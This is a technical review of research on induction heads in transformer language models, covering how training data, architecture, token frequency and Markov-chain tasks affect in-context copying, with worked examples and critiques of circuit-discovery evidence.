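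Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction heads in each layer. Performance on the simpler tasks fell by 15 to 23 per cent in the natural-text models and by 5 to 15 per cent in the models trained on forward copies. Sabry and Belz suggest that Bi-Induct creates spare induction heads that can replace one another. This is plausible, but the smallest models are weak evidence for it. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model improved its performance by 17 per cent, a change about as large as the difference between the two training methods. The ablation is described as removing "the top 2 per cent" of heads, but each layer had only 12 to 24, so removing even one per layer meant removing 4 to 8 per cent of the total.

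The reversed snippets produced almost no heads that copy backwards, with scores never above about 0.04. A repetition prior would have reduced the loss on the second half of these snippets from about 10 nats to about 3 without any information about the token order. Sabry and Belz did not test whether the models learned such a prior.

The snippets also made the largest models worse at predicting natural text. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, was 14.9 on natural text for the largest Bi-Induct models and 14.1 for the model without snippets. Having less natural text to learn from might therefore have cancelled out any benefit from practising induction.

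### Better copying with fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi changed the architecture instead of the training data. Their Copy-Paste Language Models have an extra output component that can point to an earlier token in the text.

1. The component compares the model's current state with its state at each earlier position, and gives each position a probability.
2. It adds up the probabilities of all the positions that hold the same token.
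3. The model mixes the result with its ordinary prediction:

$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{ordinary}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

Here *v* is a possible next token and $\lambda$ is the weight on copying, which the model recomputes at each position. The model learns when to copy only from predicting the next token.

At 1.7 billion parameters, these models predicted the second copy of a random sequence almost perfectly at every length tested. On 64 random tokens repeated once, they had 4 heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. With 1,024 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy. Guessing uniformly would have given a loss of 10.8, and knowing only that the next token had appeared before would have given about 6.9. The ordinary model was therefore confidently wrong, even though it had more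 induction heads on the shorter test.

The number of induction heads is thus a poor measure of how well a model copies. This barely weakens the 2022 claim, because the new component does much the same thing as an induction head. Godey and Artzi suggest that the component takes over work that the attention heads would otherwise share.

The models also did better on most benchmarks. Godey and Artzi attribute this to more of the training signal reaching the rest of the model, not to other abilities depending on copying. By their measure, the ordinary output layer loses over 99 per cent of the signal on the way, and the copying component opens another path. When they blocked the signal along this path, most of the benefit disappeared. The models were also better at predicting tokens that they did not copy. The benchmark results are therefore not evidence that induction produces in-context learning.

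### Repeated bigrams as a cause of induction heads

Induction heads form only when induction helps predict the training data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measured how much it must help, treating two properties of repeated bigrams separately.

- Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the same context. After "the cat sat, the", the second "the" is an example.
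- Reliability is how often the repeated token has the same successor as before. It is high if "cat" usually comes next again.

They generated text from the bigram statistics of a web corpus, adjusted it to have a chosen frequency and reliability, and trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations. Induction heads formed only when both values were high enough. According to the curve that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of one half when

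$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The successor has to be the same about 37 per cent of the time if a tenth of the tokens are repeats, but only 20 per cent of the time if half of them are.

Reliability had more than twice as much influence as frequency. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9 per cent of tokens complete a repeated bigram, and induction heads formed. With the values swapped, the percentage is the same, but no induction heads formed. In the second text, tokens recur constantly but the tokens that follow them keep changing. A repetition prior would be useful there and induction would not, so the result helps to separate the two explanations. Models form induction heads in response to repetition that makes the next token predictable, rather than repetition in general.

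Token frequencies had a smaller effect. In another experiment with artificial text, Aoyama and colleagues compared uniform, bell-shaped and Zipfian token frequencies, with and without categories of similar tokens. These differences mattered only near the threshold. When repeats had a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the text with both Zipfian frequencies and categories. When each token was independent of the one before it in the underlying statistics, no heads passed the prefix-matching test, even with very frequent and reliable repeats.

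With natural text, Aoyama and colleagues could predict when induction heads would form from the context length and the number of sequences in each training step. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. These results help explain why the models in the 2022 study, which had similar training settings, all formed induction heads in roughly the same window. They also make that shared timing weaker evidence, because models on the same schedule would probably acquire many other abilities at similar times.

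## Copying random tokens of different frequency

An induction circuit that worked for any token would copy rare tokens as reliably as common ones, but Olsson and colleagues didn't test the most common or the rarest tokens. Two later studies varied the frequency of the copied tokens. The first found that models copy rarer tokens less accurately, and the second examined whether models use a different circuit to copy them.

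### Literal sequence copying

In literal sequence copying, a prompt contains a pattern of random tokens, a target token, some unrelated random tokens and then the same pattern again. The model has to predict the target. After "lamp river seven cloud paper green door lamp river seven", the right answer is "cloud". In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave this task to ten Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and four LLaMA models, using 1,000 prompts for each setting.

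The first test used common whole words. Each prompt contained a ten-token pattern and ten unrelated tokens, so picking a token from the prompt at random would give the right answer about 5 per cent of the time. Pythia models with up to 70 million parameters did no better than chance. The 160-million-parameter model scored 51.8 per cent, every model from 410 million parameters up scored at least 98.6 per cent, and all the LLaMA models scored 100 per cent. The words were in random order, so the models can't have memorised the sequences.

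The models match more than the current token, as a harder version of the task shows. Niu and colleagues inserted different random tokens into the two copies of the pattern but kept the same token immediately before the target. Matching that token alone would have worked as well as before, but Pythia-12B's accuracy fell from 99.9 per cent to 70.7 per cent with ten inserted tokens. The model therefore relied on a longer match even with common words.

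Niu and colleagues used a token's index, its number in the tokenizer's vocabulary, as a proxy for its frequency. Byte-pair encoding numbers tokens roughly in the order it creates them, so tokens with low indices are usually more common. To vary frequency, the researchers divided the vocabulary into ranges of 1,000 indices and took all the tokens in a prompt from one range.

Accuracy fell as the token index rose, with a correlation across the index ranges of −0.70 in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, and −0.76 in Pythia-12B. The models copied the common whole words better than tokens from any index range. Niu and colleagues concluded that copying depends on token statistics, and that this refutes the 2022 claim that models complete such patterns whatever the tokens are.

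The gap was widest when copying first appeared. At step 512 of 143,000, Pythia-12B could copy almost nothing. By step 1,000 it could copy some tokens, mainly common ones, and across the larger models the correlation with index was about −0.95. That correlation weakened to about −0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there. The gap between the best and worst ranges also shrank, then levelled off above zero at a similar size in all models with at least 410 million parameters.

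Niu and colleagues infer that neither more training nor larger models would close the gap. The Pythia results support this only weakly, because all the Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so a rare token was equally rare for all of them. The LLaMA models are better evidence because they showed the same trend after training on different data.

### What a token's index measures

A correlation of −0.7 shows that accuracy falls fairly steadily as the index rises, but not how far it falls. It also doesn't show that frequency is the cause, because a fragment can have a low index and still seldom occur on its own. Byte-pair encoding has to create a fragment before it can build a longer word from it.

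In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted every token in The Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. About 54 per cent of the tokens that occur there are whole words in Latin letters with a space in front, and 33 per cent are fragments of words. The rest include numbers, punctuation and other scripts. Among the whole words, rarer ones tend to be longer and more often have capital letters, so an index range differs from its neighbours in these features as well as in frequency.

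Of the 50,277 entries in Pythia's vocabulary, 214 never occur in The Pile, so a model has had no chance to learn how they are used, and it has had little chance with tokens that occur only a few times. A few of these undertrained tokens could lower the average accuracy for a whole range, even if accuracy on ordinary tokens barely depended on frequency. The last index range is unusually small, with only 277 entries, yet it is one of the two ranges in Niu and colleagues' main measure of the gap. They found the same trend when they compared the best and worst ranges, but a single unusual range can also skew that comparison.

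Frequency is also unlikely to explain why whole words did better than every index range. The first range should contain the most common tokens, including many that are more common than a typical word.

### Copying tokens and copying words

One possible advantage is that models have a second way to copy words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name even if it spans several tokens.

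They found the two kinds by moving one head's output from one prompt to another. A tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing".

1. The first prompt contains a random sequence followed by "waxwing", then the same random sequence again. The next word should be "waxwing".
2. The second prompt has the same second half, but its first half consists of different random tokens, so "waxwing" never appears there.
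3. Feucht and colleagues take a head's output at the end of the repeated sequence in the first prompt and insert it at the same place in the second.
4. They measure whether this makes "ax" more likely after "w". If it does, the head was probably carrying the whole word, because a head that copied only the next token would have carried "w".

To score token induction heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. The highest-scoring heads of each kind overlapped little in the four models tested, which had about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

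Llama-2-7B could no longer copy lists of random tokens after its strongest token induction heads were removed, but it could still copy lists of English words. Removing its strongest concept induction heads left it able to copy both kinds of list but made it much worse at translating words and giving synonyms. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads and prompted the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

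A model can therefore copy a list of words with either kind of head, but may have only token induction heads to copy a list of fragments. This would make whole words easier to copy than fragments at any given frequency. It could also explain part of why accuracy falls as the index rises, if the later ranges contain fewer meaningful words.

The explanation does not fully fit Niu and colleagues' test. Their whole words were single tokens, and Feucht and colleagues found a weaker separation between the two kinds of head for single-token words. The separation was also less clear in Pythia-6.9B than in the other three models. A direct test would compare equally common words and fragments. Choosing random tokens as Feucht and colleagues did, by shuffling the tokens of real documents to avoid undertrained ones, would also help.

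### Accuracy on matched words

Bayat Makou and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, removed most of these other differences. They used only lowercase whole words, sorted them into bands by their actual frequency in The Pile, and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. Each of the four main bands had 703 words. Each prompt contained a five-word pattern, a target, ten unrelated words and the pattern again, all drawn from one band.

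| Frequency band | Occurrences per million tokens | 70M (%) | 160M (%) | 410M (%) | 1B (%) | 1.4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3 to 4.5 | 30.1 | 92.9 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 95.9 |
| Medium | 4.5 to 15 | 40.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| High | 15 to 54 | 50.2 | 96.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Very high | 54 to 186 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.4 |

Words in the top band are about 40 times as common as those in the bottom band. Accuracy more than doubled from the bottom band to the top in the smallest model, but rose by only 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points in the others. The differences were statistically significant only in the smallest model, and Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the task as largely unaffected by frequency in the larger models.

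A small effect probably remains in the larger models too. Each band had only three sets of prompts, so the significance test could easily have missed it. In the 160-million-parameter model, the standard deviation between sets was 0.4 points in both the top and bottom bands, far less than the 4-point gap between the bands. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error rate was 4.1 per cent in the bottom band and 0.6 per cent in the top band.

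The matched words also leave out the rarest tokens, where the effect could be larger. A fifth band, lower in frequency than the other four, contained only 97 lowercase words, too few to match for length. The four larger models scored between 87.1 and 98.2 per cent on this band.

### A circuit for each band

Lower accuracy on rare words could mean that models copy them with a different circuit. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, a procedure that starts with the whole model and removes edges one at a time. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component.

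1. The procedure runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, in which other words from the same band replace the second copy of the pattern.
2. For each edge, it replaces the normal signal with the signal from the corrupted prompt.
3. If this barely changes the model's predictions, it removes the edge permanently. The edges left at the end are the circuit.

They did this three times, with new words each time, for each of the four bands and for a control condition that mixed words from all four in proportion to their frequency. Across five models, this gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. When they removed the circuit instead, accuracy was below 0.5 per cent in all five models.

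In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared more edges than circuits from different bands. The larger models also had larger circuits for rarer words. Pythia-1.4B's circuits averaged 2,567 edges in the low band and 2,024 in the very high band. These structural differences alone could suggest that each band has its own circuit.

But two circuits from the same band also differed greatly. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges they shared made up 38.5 per cent of all the edges in either, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. Much of the variation seems to come from the search. If a model has two connections that do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so a slight change in the prompts can decide which one the search keeps.

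Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization: the circuits differ in structure, but there is no reliable evidence that they do different things.

### Testing circuits on other bands

In a cross-band transfer test, researchers find a circuit using words from one frequency band and run it on prompts with words from another. If a circuit did something needed only for rare words, it should lose its advantage on common ones. On average, circuits were only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on their own band, depending on the model. With a different discovery method, which selected many different edges, the advantage was at most 4.6 points.

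In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy. A circuit limited to edges found in all five conditions was much less accurate, particularly in Pythia-1.4B, but it included edges from all 25 of that model's heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. The heads that do the copying are therefore largely the same for every frequency band.

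Some of the other transfer evidence is weaker than it looks. Bayat Makou and colleagues added "band-specific" edges, defined as those found in only one condition, to the strict core and found that they helped other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own. However, in all five models, the reported gain on a circuit's own band equals the difference in accuracy between the strict core and the full circuit to three decimal places. Bayat Makou and colleagues had apparently added every edge outside the strict core, including many that most bands share. The result shows that whole circuits transfer well, but gives little evidence about edges unique to one band.

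The averages also understate the loss in accuracy when circuits from the two higher bands are used on words from the low and medium bands. The table compares their accuracy on these words with that of circuits from the low and medium bands.

| Model | Circuits from the same band (%) | Circuits from the two higher bands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 90.1 | 86.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 96.1 | 91.7 |
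| Pythia-1B | 92.0 | 83.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 82.9 | 71.7 |

In the opposite direction, circuits from the lower bands came within 2 points of the higher bands' own circuits, and sometimes did better. This is likely because the lower-band circuits are larger. The procedure removes more edges when the words are common, and some of those edges still help with rarer words. Rare words may need more of the same circuit, which would be a real dependence on frequency but would not require a second mechanism.

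Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the small own-band advantage is a side effect of using signals from corrupted prompts, because it disappears when they replace the removed signals with zeros. But zeros reduced accuracy almost to nothing in the three largest models, leaving little to compare. The circuits worked better when the signals were replaced with their averages. The advantage was then not statistically significant, but in those three models it grew to 5 to 7 points, so a small real advantage is still possible.

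### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

All these comparisons use edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the procedure selected. Many circuit studies instead use source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge.

A head in the first layer of Pythia-1.4B has nearly 400 outgoing edges, and selecting one of them at source level restores all the others. The strict core of that model's circuits was 97.4 per cent accurate at source level and 12.4 per cent accurate at edge level, a difference of 85 points. In the smallest model the difference was 22 points.

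Source-level evaluation is reasonable for a claim about which heads matter. It can't show that the selected connections are enough, because it restores hundreds of connections that the procedure removed. It also can't distinguish two circuits that use the same heads but connect them differently, so it can hide differences between bands.

### Swapping activations between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared the bands without using the discovered circuits. In an interchange intervention, they took the model's activations at the last position of one prompt and inserted them at the last position of another, whose words came from a different band. The four larger models then predicted the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

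This shows that models represent the answer similarly whatever its frequency, but it is weaker evidence that they find the answer in the same way. The swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, and had no effect in the first three layers. Activations in those late layers probably already contained the copied word, so two different copying mechanisms could pass the test if they both produced the answer in the same form.

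### A task with two known mechanisms

As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt indicated which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy its answer by induction, and the other required it to ignore the earlier text and answer from a fixed table it had memorised in training.

Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP layers did the reverse. The researchers then searched for circuits in those six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for different rules. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

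The method can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism. This example was easy because one rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLP layers. If a model used slightly different induction heads for rare words, the difference would be much harder to detect.

### Rare nouns and verb agreement

The second natural task was subject-verb agreement. After "The curtains near the scaffold", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose nouns from different frequency bands and found another 75 circuits. In the three bands they could match for word length, circuits were only 0.2 to 1.9 points better on their own band, and the advantage was significant only in Pythia-410M. Edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

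However, circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger. In four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common nouns to rare ones than from rare to common, the reverse of the pattern in copying. The results may differ because the answer in the agreement task is always "is" or "are", so only the prompt contains rare words, while in the copying task the answer is rare too.

### What the transfer tests could miss

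For copying, the transfer test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so it could miss much smaller ones. The test also treats each edge as either present at every position in the prompt or absent from all of them. If a model used the same edge at one position for common words and at another for rare words, the circuits would look the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues found slight but consistent differences between bands in how the importance of shared edges was spread across positions, but they did not test whether these differences affected copying.

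A single attention head might also handle common and rare words differently without any change in its connections. The tests can't rule this out because they compare whole heads and MLP layers. They also cover only models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest in Niu and colleagues' study.

### How one circuit can give different accuracies

Niu and colleagues argue that an induction algorithm can't explain why models copy common tokens better than rare ones. But the output of an induction circuit is only one contribution to a model's prediction. The model also encodes how common each token is, which could affect the prediction after the circuit has done the copying.

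Suppose an induction circuit adds 6 to the score of whatever token it copies, and the strongest competing token has a score of 5. A common target that starts at 2 ends at 8 and becomes the model's top prediction. A rare target that starts at −2 ends at 4 and stays below the competing token, even though the circuit added the same amount to its score.

The results on matched words fit this explanation. In the four larger models, the target was among the five most likely words at least 99 per cent of the time, so when the model chose the wrong word, the right one usually ranked just below it. Bayat Makou and colleagues also used LogitLens to find the layer at which the prediction settles. This happened 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the model for low-frequency words, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for high-frequency words. The delay remained when they used TunedLens. If a rare word starts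 with a lower score, later layers would have to raise it more for the word to outrank its competitors, although the researchers say the cause of the delay is still unclear.

A second possibility is that the circuit itself works less well on rare tokens. A model may represent rare tokens less precisely because it has seen them less often. The circuit's connections would be the same, but an induction head would match rare tokens more weakly, so the circuit would add less to the target's score.

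Either explanation is consistent with the claim that models copy by induction, but limits the claim that this works for any tokens. Measuring how much the induction heads raise the target's score in each frequency band would help distinguish the two explanations. If the increase is the same for rare and common words, the problem lies outside the copying circuit, but if it is smaller for rare words, the circuit depends on frequency.

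## Counting tokens and counting transitions in Markov chains

In natural text, an induction circuit and an in-context unigram model often make the same prediction, and corpus statistics complicate the comparison further. The two are much easier to compare on sequences from a Markov chain, because researchers can calculate exactly what each strategy would predict.

A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each row of its transition matrix corresponds to one current state and gives the probability of every possible next state. In these experiments the states are tokens.

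In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 100 tokens, usually with two or three different tokens. They drew a new random transition matrix for every sequence, so on average across the training set, each token follows every other token equally often, and corpus unigrams and bigrams both predict a uniform distribution. A repetition prior doesn't help either once every token has appeared. Any better prediction has to come from counts in the prompt, which could be counts of tokens or of transitions.

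### Three strategies on one sequence

Suppose the prompt is a b a b a c a b a. It contains five a's, three b's and one c, so the in-context unigram strategy gives probability 5/9 to a, 3/9 to b and 1/9 to c. The prompt ends in a, so the bigram strategy uses only the tokens that followed the four earlier a's. Those were b three times and c once, which gives 3/4 to b and 1/4 to c.

Adding one count for each possible token changes the estimate to 4/7 for b, 2/7 for c and 1/7 for a. This is the best estimate from the transition counts, because Edelman and colleagues drew each row of the matrix uniformly from all possible distributions.

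To find out which strategy a model follows, researchers compare its probabilities with those of each strategy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the strategy's probability for token *i* and $q_i$ is the model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The table uses an invented model that gives a 0.2, b 0.5 and c 0.3.

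| Strategy | a | b | c | Divergence from the model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.07 |
| In-context unigram | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 0.32 |
| In-context bigram, no added counts | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.26 |
| In-context bigram, one added count per token | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 0.01 |

This model is closest to the bigram strategy with added counts. A single prompt could mislead, so researchers average the divergence over many sequences. The strategies' predictions also have to differ. When Edelman and colleagues used more than three distinct tokens, they needed sequences of 200 tokens for the unigram and bigram strategies to differ enough to show which one the model was following.

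As another control, Park and colleagues shuffled the prompt. Shuffling leaves every token's count unchanged but destroys the transitions, so it should barely affect a model that counts tokens and badly damage one that counts transitions.

### The unigram plateau

The models of Edelman and colleagues went through three stages. Their predictions were nearly uniform at first, then quickly approached the in-context unigram strategy and stayed close to it for a long time. The loss then fell sharply a second time, almost to that of the best possible predictor, as the predictions diverged less from the bigram strategy and more from the unigram strategy. Ten training runs with different random seeds all followed this course, though the second drop came at slightly different times.

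During the plateau, the models used the prompt to improve their predictions, but they lacked a working induction circuit. A test that measured only whether the prompt improved predictions would not have revealed that they lacked one.

As the predictions changed, attention in the two layers went from uniform to the patterns of an induction circuit. A one-layer model never made the second drop. When the next token depended on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages (uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram), while models with a single head never did better than bigrams.

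Models trained on natural language also pass through unigram and bigram stages, but the counts in those stages come from the training corpus, while here they come from the prompt.

### Why the change is abrupt

The two halves of an induction circuit achieve little separately. The second layer has almost nothing to match until the first layer copies something specific, and the copied information goes unused until the second layer matches against it.

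Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved that a simplified two-layer transformer can get stuck at each strategy that uses a shorter context than the data require. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is almost flat at these strategies because the effect of any small adjustment depends only on the tokens the model already uses, and its predictions are already as good as those tokens allow. The proof assumes infinitely long sequences and very large weights.

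They also trained the simplified model on chains in which the next token depended on the previous two. At first, both heads in the first layer averaged over the whole text. Later both attended to the previous token, which made one of them redundant, and the model stayed at the bigram level for a while. Then one head shifted to the token two positions back.

With chains of ten tokens, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* attributes a model's escape from the unigram plateau to two weak biases, which it derives theoretically.

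- A random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the token it was at two steps earlier. On average it does so about 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Attending to the previous token is therefore slightly useful even without any matching.
- If some token often follows the current one, then the text before its occurrences contains slightly more copies of the current token than usual. This makes matching slightly useful even while the first layer still averages over everything.

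Both biases shrink as sequences get longer, which agrees with the flat slope that Varre and colleagues found in the limit of infinite length. Once attention to the previous token and matching are both strong enough, each makes the other more useful and the loss falls steeply.

The researchers tested this account by replacing the second-to-last token of each sequence with a random one, which removed the first bias. As the theory predicted, attention to the previous token then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The first bias is a small statistical regularity that starts the induction circuit forming but is not needed later. It acts mainly through a path in the network that the finished circuit does not use.

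### Does the unigram stage delay induction?

Edelman and colleagues suspected that the unigram strategy slows the learning of the bigram strategy. To test this, they varied the two-token chains used in training. These ranged from chains where counting tokens was nearly the best strategy to chains where both tokens were equally common in the long run, so counting them was no better than guessing. Models trained on chains without a unigram signal learned the bigram strategy much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

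But removing the unigram signal also made the transitions more informative. In the original two-token chains, the probability of moving to a given token differs by an average of 1/3 depending on the current token. In the chains without a unigram signal, it differs by about 1/2. A stronger bigram signal could speed up learning by itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the simpler strategy. A calculation for a simplified model gives some independent support for the idea that this strategy slows learning. With the original chains, the first training step pushes the first layer strongly towards the current token, which suits the unigram strategy. Without the unigram signal, this push disappears. Edelman and colleagues say only that the unigram solution "may delay" the bigram one.

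Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found a case where a simpler strategy seems to help. Each prompt listed eight labeled items, then gave another item from one of the same classes for the model to label. There were 32 possible labels. Accuracy first rose slowly from about 1 in 32 towards 1 in 8 because the model learned to guess among the labels in the prompt, a repetition prior. Then an induction head formed abruptly and accuracy became almost perfect.

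Reddy removed the benefit of guessing among the labels in the prompt by putting every possible label in every prompt exactly once. Only two of six training runs learned to use the prompt properly, and the other four settled on a poor solution. In Reddy's explanation, the guessing stage trains the output layers to turn a label's vector into the right answer, and an induction head also needs them to do this. Large language models often use the same vectors for input and output tokens, and Reddy notes that this might make the guessing stage unnecessary.

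Bietti and colleagues saw something similar in their trigger-token task, which mixes corpus bigrams with a few trigger-output pairs that change between sequences. They froze different weight matrices for the first 300 training steps and found that the attention matrices learned nothing until the matrix that turns attended tokens into predictions had started to learn. That matrix could learn while attention was still uniform, because the output that follows a trigger's second appearance is certain to have occurred earlier in the text, which isn't true of most other tokens. Repetition therefore provided the signal from which the induction head developed.

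These results are compatible. A simpler strategy could help when it trains a component that the induction circuit will also use, and delay the circuit when it moves a component away from what the circuit needs. The evidence that it helps is somewhat stronger, since Reddy's models often failed altogether without the simpler stage, but it comes from six runs of one small network.

### How the training data affect what a model learns

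*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* points out that sequences from one fixed table of bigrams often lack the consistent repeated patterns that would make an induction head useful. The trigger pairs supply those patterns. Bietti and colleagues found that models learned to use these pairs more slowly when there were fewer triggers, when the triggers were always the same rare characters, or when the triggers varied between sequences.

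Models trained on output characters that followed the corpus bigrams were less accurate on outputs that were unlikely under those bigrams. Models trained on uniformly random outputs did well on both likely and unlikely ones. A mechanism learned where the prompt and the corpus tend to agree may therefore work less well where they disagree.

Reddy used two tests to distinguish answering from memory from using the prompt. In one, the prompt contained no item from the class in question, so the model could answer only from memory. In the other, the classes were new or had swapped labels, so the model could get the right answer only from the prompt. Models relied more on the prompt when there were more classes, more variation within each class, or several items from the same class in one prompt.

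When class frequencies followed Zipf's law, the network memorised the labels of the most common classes but learned to use the prompt to label the rare ones. A correct answer about a common class is therefore weak evidence of an induction head, even in a network that has one, unless the prompt gives the class a different label from the one in training.

### When the same chains come back

The design of Edelman and colleagues depends on drawing a new matrix for every sequence. Park and colleagues instead drew their training sequences from a fixed set of chains, so a model can memorise the transition matrices and use the prompt only to identify which chain produced it. This retrieval can rely on token counts or on transitions, so there are four strategies to compare instead of two.

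With 128 training chains, the model's predictions on unfamiliar chains improved suddenly after about 600 training steps, when an induction head formed. Later the model went back to relying on what it had memorised, and its predictions got worse on unfamiliar chains but not on the training chains.

In a similar experiment, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them without forming an induction head. Models trained on more chains formed an induction head first and could still memorise the chains later. The researchers estimate that this later memorisation stops occurring at around 7,000 chains. The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit develops faster. It roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the growth of attention to the previous token, and rose tenfold when they made memorisation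 easier by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain.

The memorising circuit's first layer also attends to the previous token, so a previous-token head alone is not evidence of induction. The circuits differ in the second layer, which in the memorising circuit averages over the whole sequence to build a vector that identifies the chain, rather than looking for matches. When the researchers moved this vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the model predicted according to the first chain's transition matrix.

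Park and colleagues reproduced their model's predictions almost exactly with a weighted mixture of the four strategies. They conclude that in-context learning is a mixture of competing algorithms, and that general claims about it may not hold in every setting. But a single induction head can also produce a mixture, so a good fit doesn't show that the model contains a separate mechanism for each strategy.

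### Exact and partial matches

Exact matches become scarce when the next token depends on more than one earlier token. With five different tokens there are 25 possible pairs, so a sequence of 64 contains each pair only two or three times on average. Classical n-gram models use smoothing, which combines estimates from long contexts with more reliable estimates from shorter ones. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows that an induction circuit can smooth estimates by giving partial matches some weight.

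In the version that depends on the last two tokens, the circuit compares the current pair with every earlier pair and gives the token after it a weight of

$$e^{\beta m}$$

where *m* is the number of matching positions (0, 1 or 2) and $\beta$ sets how strongly the head prefers better matches. Each matching token therefore multiplies the weight by $e^{\beta}$.

In the sequence a b a b a c a b a, the current pair is "b a". It occurred twice before, followed once by b and once by c. The pair "c a" matches only in its last token, and b followed it. The other four pairs match in neither position, and a followed all of them. The table shows how the prediction depends on the multiplier.

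| Multiplier for each matching token | a (%) | b (%) | c (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all positions count equally) | 57 | 29 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 36 |
| 10 | 2 | 51 | 47 |
| Unlimited (exact matches only) | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A multiplier of 1 gives unigram counts over the last seven tokens, and an unlimited multiplier gives exact counting. In between, the partial match after "c a" shifts the prediction towards b. The circuit relies more on partial matches when exact ones are rare, whereas the classical method fixes the weight on each context length in advance.

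A special token at the start of the text provides another kind of smoothing. The head can always attend to it, which adds the same small amount to every token's count, much like the added counts in the earlier example.

The researchers trained transformers on two kinds of chain with five tokens. In the first, each pair had its own independent probabilities, so partial matches carried no real information and adding counts was the best form of smoothing. Counting without smoothing did badly on short sequences, but the trained models came close to the best possible predictor, with or without the start token. In the second, pairs ending in the same token had similar probabilities. The trained models clearly beat smoothing with any fixed number of added counts on these chains, and a hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers did as well as the trained models.

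The models' attention patterns also matched this circuit, which matters because good predictions alone wouldn't show that the models used it. The first layer copied the two previous tokens, and the second layer spread its attention over full and partial matches. It gave more weight to a match in the most recent token, which was the more informative one. A standard transformer with MLP layers showed the same pattern.

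When the context is a single token, the circuit's output is exactly a blend of the unigram and bigram strategies. A model whose predictions lie between the two may therefore have one induction head that matches loosely, rather than two competing mechanisms. Researchers would have to look at the attention patterns or ablate individual heads to tell which it has.

### A task without tokens

Some shortcuts exist only because tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. If the triggers are fixed, for example, a model can learn an induction head that works only for them. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) removes the vocabulary.

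1. The context is a series of independent random vectors, all from the same Gaussian distribution.
2. One position is chosen at random, and the last vector in the prompt (the query) is a noisy relative of the vector there.
3. The model has to output the vector that came right after the chosen one, or a fixed linear transformation of it.

No vector is more common than another, none has a usual successor, and the matching vector differs from the others only in its correlation with the query. Memorised pairs and frequencies therefore don't help.

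A weak equivalent of a repetition prior remains. In the main example there are eight context vectors, seven of which could be the answer. A model that always predicted the average of those seven would remove only a seventh of the avoidable squared error. With 1,024 vectors, it would remove about a thousandth. A repetition prior helps far more on repeated random tokens.

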